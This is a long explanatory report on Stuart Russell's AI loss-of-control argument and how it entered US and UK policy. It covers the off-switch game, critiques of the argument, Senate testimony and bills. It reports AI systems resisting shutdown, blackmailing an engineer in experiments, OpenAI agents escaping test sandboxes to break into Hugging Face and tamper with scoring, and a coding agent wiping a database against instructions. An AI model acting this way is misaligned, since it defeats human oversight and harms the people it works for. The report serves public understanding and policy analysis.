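# How AI researchers' warnings about loss of control entered government policy, United Nations work and public debate

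## Russell's control argument and how to recognise it in policy

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Computer scientists have written about the possibility since AI research began, mostly as speculation, and legislators now write about it too. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most capable models must identify and report. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act treats it as a risk that companies must assess and reduce. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects these examples for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

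Stuart Russell is one of the best-known researchers behind the warnings. He is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). In *Human Compatible* (2019), he explains to general readers why he thinks the field designs its machines the wrong way, and he has made the same argument to the United States Senate.

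### The argument, premise by premise

Russell gives a compact version in an essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2022). It comes down to four claims:

1. Engineers build AI systems to achieve objectives that people supply.
2. People cannot specify what they want completely and correctly.
3. A capable machine with a fixed objective will act to prevent interference, because a machine that someone has switched off does not achieve its objective.
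4. Greater capability therefore makes an error in the objective worse, since the machine pursues the wrong thing more effectively and is harder to correct.

Russell calls the practice of building machines to achieve objectives that people supply the "standard model" of AI. A route planner is given a destination and something to minimise, such as travel time, and finds the best route. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, is given a numerical reward and learns the behaviour that maximises it. Economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way, so his criticism applies to their fields as well.

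The objective in chess is easy to write down, but in the real world almost any objective leaves out something that people care about. Russell thinks there is very little chance of getting it entirely right. His example is the software that selects content on social media. Its designers typically set it to maximise clicks, and he argues that it learns to change users so that their clicks become more predictable. He adds that this may contribute to polarisation. The example illustrates his argument well but is weak evidence for it, because researchers still dispute how much harm these systems have done.

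A machine can resist correction even if nobody has given it a will to live. People new to the argument find resistance to correction the strangest claim because it sounds as if it would require one. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Staying switched on helps a machine achieve nearly any goal, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and so does acquiring money, computing power or other resources.

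The problem also has no obvious fix. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) summarises what Nate Soares and others found when they tried to assign a value to shutdown. If the value is too low, the machine resists being shut down. If it is too high, the machine has a reason to provoke people into pressing the button. If designers set the value so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result falls short of the best.

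Together, these claims form what this report calls the control argument: if a machine were more capable than people and pursued an objective different from what they want, they could not reliably correct or stop it. The argument includes no prediction about whether or when anyone will build such a machine.

Most of Russell's argument is older than his career. In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and to take control at some stage. He considered turning off the power at strategic moments as a safeguard, but found the prospect humbling even if that worked. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, added the point about objectives in 1960. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. I. J.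 Good, Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later added to the argument. Russell's contribution was to tie the danger to the textbook definition of AI and to propose a different definition.

### Why an uncertain machine might leave its off switch alone

Russell's alternative, from *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. He and his colleagues call the mathematical version an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both act to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff is.

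*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, applied this to shutdown. In the paper, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing any human check; switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero; or announce its plan and wait, leaving a person free to switch it off or let it go ahead.

Suppose the robot's information gives the action a probability of 0.8 of being worth +10 to the person, and a probability of 0.2 of being worth −20. The expected values are:

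- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is the best choice because the person presses the switch exactly when the action would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to a good outcome and to a bad one. The margin is the smaller of the expected gain from the good outcomes (here 8) and the expected loss that the person prevents in the bad ones (here 4). The same reasoning applies to using any free and accurate information.

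But people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e in either direction, stopping a good action or permitting a bad one, deferring is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20), which simplifies to 8 − 12e. This is more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below one third. If the person is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 6.8 and the robot waits. If the person is wrong four times in ten, deferring is worth 3.2, and a robot designed only to maximise the person's welfare does better by ignoring the switch.

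A robot that is sure an action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by waiting, where e is the chance of human error, so even the slightest chance of error gives it a reason to disable the switch. The paper uses this result to argue against machines that take their objective for granted. But it also includes an example where overriding the person seems right, in which a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone and nobody would want the child to be able to switch it off.

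The game proves that a capable machine need not resist shutdown, because there is at least one coherent design in which deference follows from the machine's own objective. The result is more limited than an enthusiastic reader might assume.

The argument assumes that the robot's payoff is the person's payoff. The robot may not know what the person wants but is never indifferent to it, and the game offers no method for building such a robot. The robot's uncertainty also may not last. If more evidence raises the probability of a good outcome in the example from 0.8 to 0.98, acting at once is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the robot waits only for a person who errs less than about 4% of the time. A machine that learns quickly would defer only to people who make fewer and fewer mistakes, which is awkward for a theory of how to control very capable machines. The loss of deference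 may do no harm if the machine has by then learned people's preferences correctly, but if it has become confident and wrong, this is the situation the design was meant to avoid.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their game has a single round and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Given another source, the robot might disable the switch first, learn what it needs, and then decide. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is safer to correct but less useful, and in their simulations the loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose among. Companies that sell capable products therefore have a reason to make them less uncertain than safety would require.

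Later work has relaxed the assumptions, but the argument still depends on human competence. The 2016 paper modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as typically unrealistic and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot leaves the switch alone when the person is imperfectly rational only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty is not sufficient, as the one-third threshold shows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and sets a demanding standard for success: the machine must switch off safely on command, neither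 block nor trigger its own shutdown, and do its job well the rest of the time.

A law requiring every system to have a shutdown mechanism ensures that a switch exists, but Russell's concern, which the off-switch game illustrates, is whether the machine has a reason not to disable it.

### Is control really so fragile?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out a rival view to Russell's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their disagreement with him is separate from the charge that warnings like his are hype or a distraction, which is about motives and priorities. They grant that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Like Russell, they trace misalignment, the mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, to the difficulty of specifying objectives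 completely.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Russell about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Russell expects a capable machine to acquire the means to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations can keep capability from turning into power with fairly ordinary tools: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when a measurement passes a limit, and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task needs. Their optimism depends on the claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI.

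In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the planet into a paperclip factory and fights off anyone who interferes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give such a machine control of the planet. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly took the order literally, they say, it might run red lights or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They agree that systems that learn from a single numerical reward over a long period are notorious for going wrong. One boat-racing program, for example, circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. But they argue that in open-ended settings such systems will be more ineffective than dangerous.

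This is a good answer to a machine that fails openly, but a weaker one to a machine that behaves well in tests and badly later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, arguing that developers can examine a system's internals and that advances in AI also improve detection. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could find out. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025 about an asteroid with roughly a 2% chance of striking the earth in 2032.

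In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and tools. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible as set. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some tried to interfere with the scoring.

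Two parts of Russell's argument fit these events fairly well. The agents pursued a score instead of what the evaluators intended, and they acquired access that nobody had given them. They did so during a test, which counts against the view that organisations will catch bad behaviour in low-stakes settings before it matters. But breaking out of a test environment is much less serious than defeating everyone's efforts to correct the agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from that summer, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 of the institute's own scale of loss of control.

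Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also write that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that control will keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest in it. In 2025 they had argued that people could stay in control without any technical breakthrough. They are now closer to Russell on whether the problem needs new research. They still differ from him on where to look for the solution, because they put little weight on alignment alone and a great deal on measures outside the model.

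Another objection is that AI's effects will arrive slowly. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry but said that a new capability's effects will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks. The Substack writer oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that this is a non sequitur, because impacts may arrive gradually at first without AI being an ordinary technology. She seems right about the logic. Slow adoption matters a great deal for policy because it gives people time to find a remedy, but it does not refute Russell's premises.

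### Machines that imitate people

A deeper difficulty is that current systems do not look like the machines in Russell's first premise. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This training shapes the model without giving it a goal to pursue afterwards, and nobody writes down an objective for it to achieve in the world. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously maximise anything. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require acting as a maximiser, though they leave open whether the same holds for machines well beyond that level.

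A defender of the older argument can answer that training doesn't end with prediction. Developers go on to train these models with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, and the agents that pursued their own test scores behaved much as the standard model would suggest. Russell himself made a different argument at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026. He said that researchers tried to build rational machines from the late 1950s until about 2020, then found a completely different way to make intelligence, by imitating human beings. He described the resulting systems as "imitation humans". The people who wrote the training text want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and he expects systems that imitate them to end up with the same objectives.

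Russell cited experiments in which a model has reason to expect a shutdown. According to the Hindustan Times, he said that in some of them, systems searched the email of the engineer responsible, found that he was doing something wrong, and blackmailed him. Russell took this to show a strong self-preservation instinct. The behaviour is evidence that a language model will not always accept correction, but it does not show why. The experimenters constructed the situation, and a model might act this way because it has absorbed a human attachment to life, because it is working out how to complete a task, or because its training text contains many stories in which someone in that position resorts to blackmail.

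The restatement changes the source of the problem. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues said that self-preservation follows from having any goal, not from a built-in instinct. Ten years later Russell describes something close to an instinct, which the machine has picked up from people. The error now lies in objectives that nobody chose, rather than in one that someone wrote down badly. This also makes his remedy harder to apply, because the off-switch game requires a designer who can make human preferences the machine's only objective, and training by imitation does not give the designer that choice.

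The outcome he describes has also changed. In his later scenario, AI systems take over the internet to prevent a shutdown. People could still regain control by switching off the internet, but the resulting collapse of supply chains would cost tens of trillions of dollars and kill thousands or even millions of people. "So they would basically be holding us to ransom," he said. The off switch would still work, but the harm from using it would deter people from shutting the systems down.

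### What counts as losing control

Whether a ransom of that kind counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues looked for a shared definition and did not find one. Some writers apply the term only to machines more intelligent than people, or to a full superintelligence, while Russell requires just a "sufficiently capable machine". Some are concerned with control and others with oversight, which a system could escape while people can still stop it.

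The most important practical disagreement is over whether loss of control includes cases where people can easily regain it. Under the European code of practice, the term covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned, reserves it for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this case because the agent was not reliably under direction, but the expert report's does not, because control was easy to regain. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition is broader still and includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

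The Apollo team found no agreement on how to define loss of control, so they looked at the disasters people describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept the passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a particular result. Forty of these met at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only twelve were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost, and four of those ended in human extinction.

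From this they propose three degrees. *Deviation* is harm below about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for events of national significance. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage that people can contain, perhaps with great difficulty. Russell's ransom seems to belong here. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and total, as in extinction. The least damaging of the twelve scenarios came to about $30 billion, so none of them counts as deviation, though a deleted database presumably would. Researchers who describe concrete scenarios and officials who write incident-reporting rules may therefore be using "loss of control" for very different events.

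The team acknowledges that its classification is rough. It describes each scenario by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the scenario is to interrupt, but uses the same cost estimate for both, so the two axes of its chart show a single measurement. The vocabulary is still useful. In its summary of the report, Apollo Research recommends different legal obligations for different degrees of loss of control, arguing that treating them alike invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones.

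### Citation, uptake and influence

Given this variation, the phrase "loss of control" in an official document is very weak evidence of where the idea came from. *Citation* means that the text names Russell, his colleagues or their work. *Uptake* means that the text uses the argument's reasoning or wording, whether or not it names anyone. *Influence* means that the policy differs from what it would have been without the experts' advocacy.

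One of these can easily occur without the others. A committee can list Russell among its witnesses and then legislate about something else. A drafter who has never heard of Russell can reproduce his reasoning after reading Bostrom, Omohundro or a newspaper account of a runaway agent. Influence is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without Russell's argument. Any law passed after the summer of 2026, for instance, might instead be a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

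This report compares countries and institutions by asking four questions about each official text. Does it cite Russell or his colleagues? Did they contribute to it as witnesses, advisers or authors? Does it use their reasoning? Does it impose a duty on anyone?

Citation and participation can mostly be checked in the record, though taking part in a meeting does not prove that someone changed its outcome. Deciding whether a text uses the argument's reasoning takes more judgement. A text about criminals using AI to make a weapon concerns misuse and does not use the control argument. A text warning that people may become unable to shut down a model states the argument's conclusion, but it makes the argument only if it also gives some version of the reason, such as an objective that people failed to specify properly, an incentive to avoid correction, or a danger that grows with capability. Russell's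 restatement adds another possible reason, that the system has copied human goals from its training text.

Duty needs separate treatment, because people can support the same rule for different reasons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan oppose precautionary limits on which models companies may release, and prefer to spend on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Yet they count transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with those who regard AI as an abnormal danger. Both sides could therefore support a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans, and passing it would not show that legislators had accepted the control argument.

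## Russell's argument before the United States Congress

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified before the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks behind current AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws". He and Hawley later wrote a legislative framework and then a bill, but by early October 2026 Congress had enacted neither.

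### How Russell put the problem to senators

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* devotes many pages to the history of AI, how language models work, and existing harms such as bias and disinformation. In it, Russell describes the problem of control as the question of how people can keep power, forever, over machines that will eventually be more powerful than they are.

Russell answered partly with the argument about badly specified objectives. He called it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. He added that a more intelligent system might deceive people about its intentions.

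He also told senators that language models make the situation worse, because nobody knows what their objectives are. He already expected them to pick up human goals by imitation, as he argued again in 2026. He described these goals, such as winning public office or a spouse, as "modes" that something in a conversation can switch on. His example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, while Roose tried to talk about garden rakes. This is weak evidence for the idea, because the chatbot may have been continuing a familiar kind of story rather than pursuing a goal, and Russell himself stressed that nobody could look inside and check.

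### What he asked Congress to do

Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He proposed instead to forbid certain recognisable behaviours, and warned that a system could avoid all of them and still be dangerous. In his written and spoken testimony he asked for measures to:

- license AI providers, and register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs;
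- make providers show that a system meets safety criteria before they deploy or sell it, with testing by third parties;
- withdraw from the market any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers, helps people to make biological weapons or defames real individuals;
- require a demonstrably effective way to terminate a system and all its copies, which the provider must use if, for example, the system starts to replicate itself;
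- create a federal agency with the power to write rules;
- ban algorithms that can decide to kill people;
- give everyone an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine;
- set standards for labelling machine-made content and for defining fairness;
- give researchers access to companies' systems and data;
- set up an international coordinating body and fund more safety research;
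- explore computer hardware that refuses to run software without proof that it is safe.

Russell did not think licensing would be a great burden. He pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open, and that about 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

Compulsory withdrawal was the most important part of Russell's case. He estimated that roughly $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build human-level AI, an amount no government agency could match. If a company could be forced to withdraw a faulty product until it proved that the fault would never recur, it would have to spend its own money finding out how the product worked. FedScoop's report on the hearing, *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023), led with this point.

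Applied literally, Russell's proposed rule against defaming real people would have taken ChatGPT, the world's best-known chatbot, off the market. In the same testimony, he described it inventing a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. He expected developers to protest that such errors were too hard to prevent, and told senators that this was no excuse. His reasoning is consistent, since a company that cannot stop its system from defaming a mayor has little basis for promising that it will never do something worse. But the rule would keep many harmless products off the market in order to improve the understanding of dangerous ones. His rules on self-replication and breaking into computers are much closer to the danger he was worried about.

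### What the senators took up

Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal listed measures of his own: licensing, independent audits, limits on some uses and transparency rules. He also said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He had already read the witnesses' written statements, so the order of speaking does not show who persuaded whom.

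Blumenthal took up Russell's comparison of Turing's 1951 warning to an email from an alien civilisation that received an out-of-office reply, saying that people now had to be "back in the office to answer that email". He restated Russell's argument less exactly, describing a device that is "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". On Russell's account, nobody needs to program the resistance.

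Blumenthal and the witnesses went further on three specific measures. Blumenthal credited Russell with the idea of a duty to be able to terminate a system, noted that Microsoft called this "safety brakes", and asked whether legislation should require it. Amodei said it made a lot of sense. Blumenthal also liked the idea of recalls, but he had seen consumers ignore them when he was a state attorney general, and he wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. He raised incident reporting himself, using aviation as his model. All three witnesses nodded, and Russell added that a recall depends on somebody reporting the failure first.

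The other senators had different concerns. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake election videos, telephone fraud and researchers' access to social media data. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and about musicians whose work AI might copy. Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, then asked about the supply of chips from Taiwan and about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for OpenAI for $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. At the end, he asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell called for an agency and for the removal of systems that behave unacceptably.

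Nobody at the hearing disputed or closely examined Russell's argument about control, and the panel included no sceptic. Like Russell, Bengio warned of losing control of superhuman AI and asked for licences. Amodei said the risks from autonomous models were further off, and used his opening remarks to warn that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. Senators can accept that warning about misuse without taking any view on whether machines will resist correction.

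### A stricter demand in December

On 6 December 2023 Russell contributed to a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". His *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) repeated much of his July account of the control problem word for word. He referred senators to the earlier testimony for his other proposals and concentrated on the principle that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

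Russell had also stated the principle in his July testimony, where he mainly described what should happen after a system misbehaved. In December he attached it to a short list of "red lines", behaviours that are forbidden outright. A developer would have to prove beforehand that its system would not copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information relevant to national security, or defame real people. A system that crossed a red line anyway would be terminated and withdrawn.

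No developer of a large language model could have supplied that proof in 2023. As Russell had explained in July, the models' internal workings are largely impossible to understand, and the available safety training makes bad answers rarer without eliminating them. Strict enforcement of his principle would have stopped the release of new language models until somebody found a better method. He might well accept that result, since in July he had written "so be it" of providers that cannot meet the criteria.

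He also extended the termination duty to open-source systems, which anyone can download and modify. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, earlier in the same statement, that users can very easily remove the safety guardrails from open-source models. They could presumably remove the termination code too, unless the hardware blocked altered copies from running. Russell did propose hardware of that kind, but he acknowledged in July that switching to it would be a huge effort for governments, industry and users.

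### A licensing framework, then a testing bill

Blumenthal and Hawley had announced their plan before the forum, on 8 September 2023. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year.

Under the outline from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment and report serious incidents. The outline would also allow people harmed by AI to sue.

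Much of this matches what Russell had asked for, but the framework contains nothing about losing control. The phrase "safety brakes", which at the July hearing meant being able to terminate a system, appears in the framework under consumer protection, where the examples are telling people when AI makes decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those are reasonable protections for someone whose loan application a computer has rejected, but they would not stop a system that was copying itself.

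The senators introduced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. By contrast, it addresses loss of control directly and leaves out most of the framework. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test AI systems whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

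Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended;
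- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Russell connects unintended goals and subverted shutdown, two central parts of the control argument, while the bill lists them as separate possibilities alongside much more ordinary failures. Read literally, the bill would count a chatbot that ignores a request for a 100-word answer as behaving contrary to its instructions. Its definition of artificial intelligence creates another difficulty, because it covers technology that makes predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and Russell had warned the same two senators that language models may have objectives that no human defined.

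The breadth of the definition matters less because the bill sets no penalty for meeting it. The ban on deployment applies to developers who refuse to participate, and the bill does not require models to pass the tests. If the department's testers found that a model disabled its own shutdown mechanism, they would write a report and recommend ways to contain the model, but the developer could still release it. A ban on deployment also would not stop a system from doing damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

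Russell had argued for an agency with rule-making powers because technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. Under the bill, however, the energy secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress even to change the computing threshold. On licensing, the bill would only require the secretary to make recommendations within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

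| Russell's proposals in 2023 | Framework, 2023 | Bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | Matches | Weakened: recommendations to Congress |
| Proof of safety before release | Weakened: testing is a condition of a licence | Weakened: developers must take part in tests but need not pass |
| Withdrawal of systems that cross red lines | Dropped | Dropped |
| A working termination mechanism | Dropped | Weakened: tests look for subverted shutdown |
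| A new agency with rule-making power | Weakened: an independent body, with no stated power to write rules | Weakened: a programme in an existing department |
| Incident reporting (Blumenthal's idea, with Russell's support) | Matches | Dropped |
| Right to know when one is dealing with a machine | Matches | Dropped |
| Labels for machine-made content | Matches for deepfakes | Dropped |
| Fairness standards | Dropped | Dropped |
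| Access for researchers | Matches for data needed to evaluate models | Dropped |
| Ban on algorithms that decide to kill | Dropped | Dropped |
| International coordinating body | Dropped | Dropped |
| More safety research | Dropped | Weakened: government testing |
| Hardware that runs only safe software | Dropped | Weakened: proposals for monitoring hardware use |

In 2023 the senators adopted several of Russell's measures but not his argument. Two years later they used much of the argument's vocabulary, though they adopted few of the measures. Neither text includes compulsory withdrawal, which Russell had named as a priority when Hawley asked.

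### The White House and Congress in 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

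The panic in that headline followed a resignation at Anthropic over the risk of human extinction and calls from industry leaders, including Amodei, to slow the technology down. But President Donald Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He also said that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

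On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Blumenthal objected that companies could decide to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). President Joe Biden's White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies four days before the 2023 hearing, where Blumenthal similarly called them "unspecific and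 unenforceable". The federal approach to the most capable models still rests largely on voluntary commitments.

Blumenthal objected to the accord at a hearing on "rogue AI" that Hawley chaired on 30 September. By then Hawley had turned to liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan to make companies pay for harm caused by agents they designed recklessly. The plan would also let prosecutors charge companies that knowingly fail to put safeguards on agents capable of crime. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence, and he was impatient with executives who talk about the end of the world while avoiding blame.

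Russell had also raised liability in 2023, when he compared releasing dangerous open-source models to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. Hawley shares his view that companies will develop AI more carefully if failure costs them money. A recall, however, could begin as soon as a system copied itself, before anyone was hurt, whereas a lawsuit for damages generally has to wait until harm has occurred. Liability therefore suits failures that a company can survive and pay for, and is least useful against the permanent loss of control that worries Russell most.

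A separate Senate negotiation has come closer to his December principle. In mid-September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care". Reuters reported that, under the terms being discussed, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models and a ban on states enforcing some of their own AI laws. Proof of reasonable care on request is a much weaker requirement than proof of safety before release, and nobody had settled what "reasonable" would mean.

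In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also replace state laws on frontier safety. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Three Senate Democrats have also introduced a risk-management bill, PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

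### What the hearing changed

The framework would probably have included licensing even without Russell's testimony. Blumenthal had it on his list before the witnesses spoke, Bengio also asked for licences, and the executive director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had raised the idea before a House committee in June 2023.

Senators associated Russell most clearly with the termination duty, although he had taken it from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, published in 2018. It was also the measure whose meaning changed within seven weeks. Incident reporting has lasted better and is now part of the FRONTIER Act, but Blumenthal suggested it.

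The 2025 bill is the one most likely to have been influenced by Russell's argument. Blumenthal heard the argument at length, and two years later he co-sponsored the bill, which has a definition that includes unintended goals and subverted shutdown. But the text does not name Russell, and its drafters clearly had other sources. It separately defines "scheming behavior" as a system deceiving its designers or operators, and Russell did not use the word "scheming" in either of his Senate statements. He had warned of deception in both, but by 2025 many other researchers had too.

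## The United Kingdom's summit, safety institute and promised law

In May 2023 Russell complained that British ministers were ignoring their own civil servants' warnings about AI. Six months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched a state institute to test the most capable models. Labour promised a binding law in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, but it had not introduced the bill by September 2026.

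### What Russell says the Foreign Office concluded

Before ChatGPT came out, Russell explained the control problem to politicians in *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences*, an article he wrote for PoliticsHome ahead of a lecture in Parliament in October 2022. He added that even if researchers learned to build safe systems, someone would still have to make sure that nobody deployed an unsafe one. Governments, companies and professional bodies had produced 300 or more sets of AI principles, and he dismissed most of them as "bland platitudes".

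The government asked him to work with it early in 2023. He later told The Times that the Foreign Office had "talked to a lot of people" and concluded that loss of control was "a plausible and extremely high-significance outcome" (Freeman, 2023, *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*). He said the government then published an approach to regulation that amounted to "Nothing to see here".

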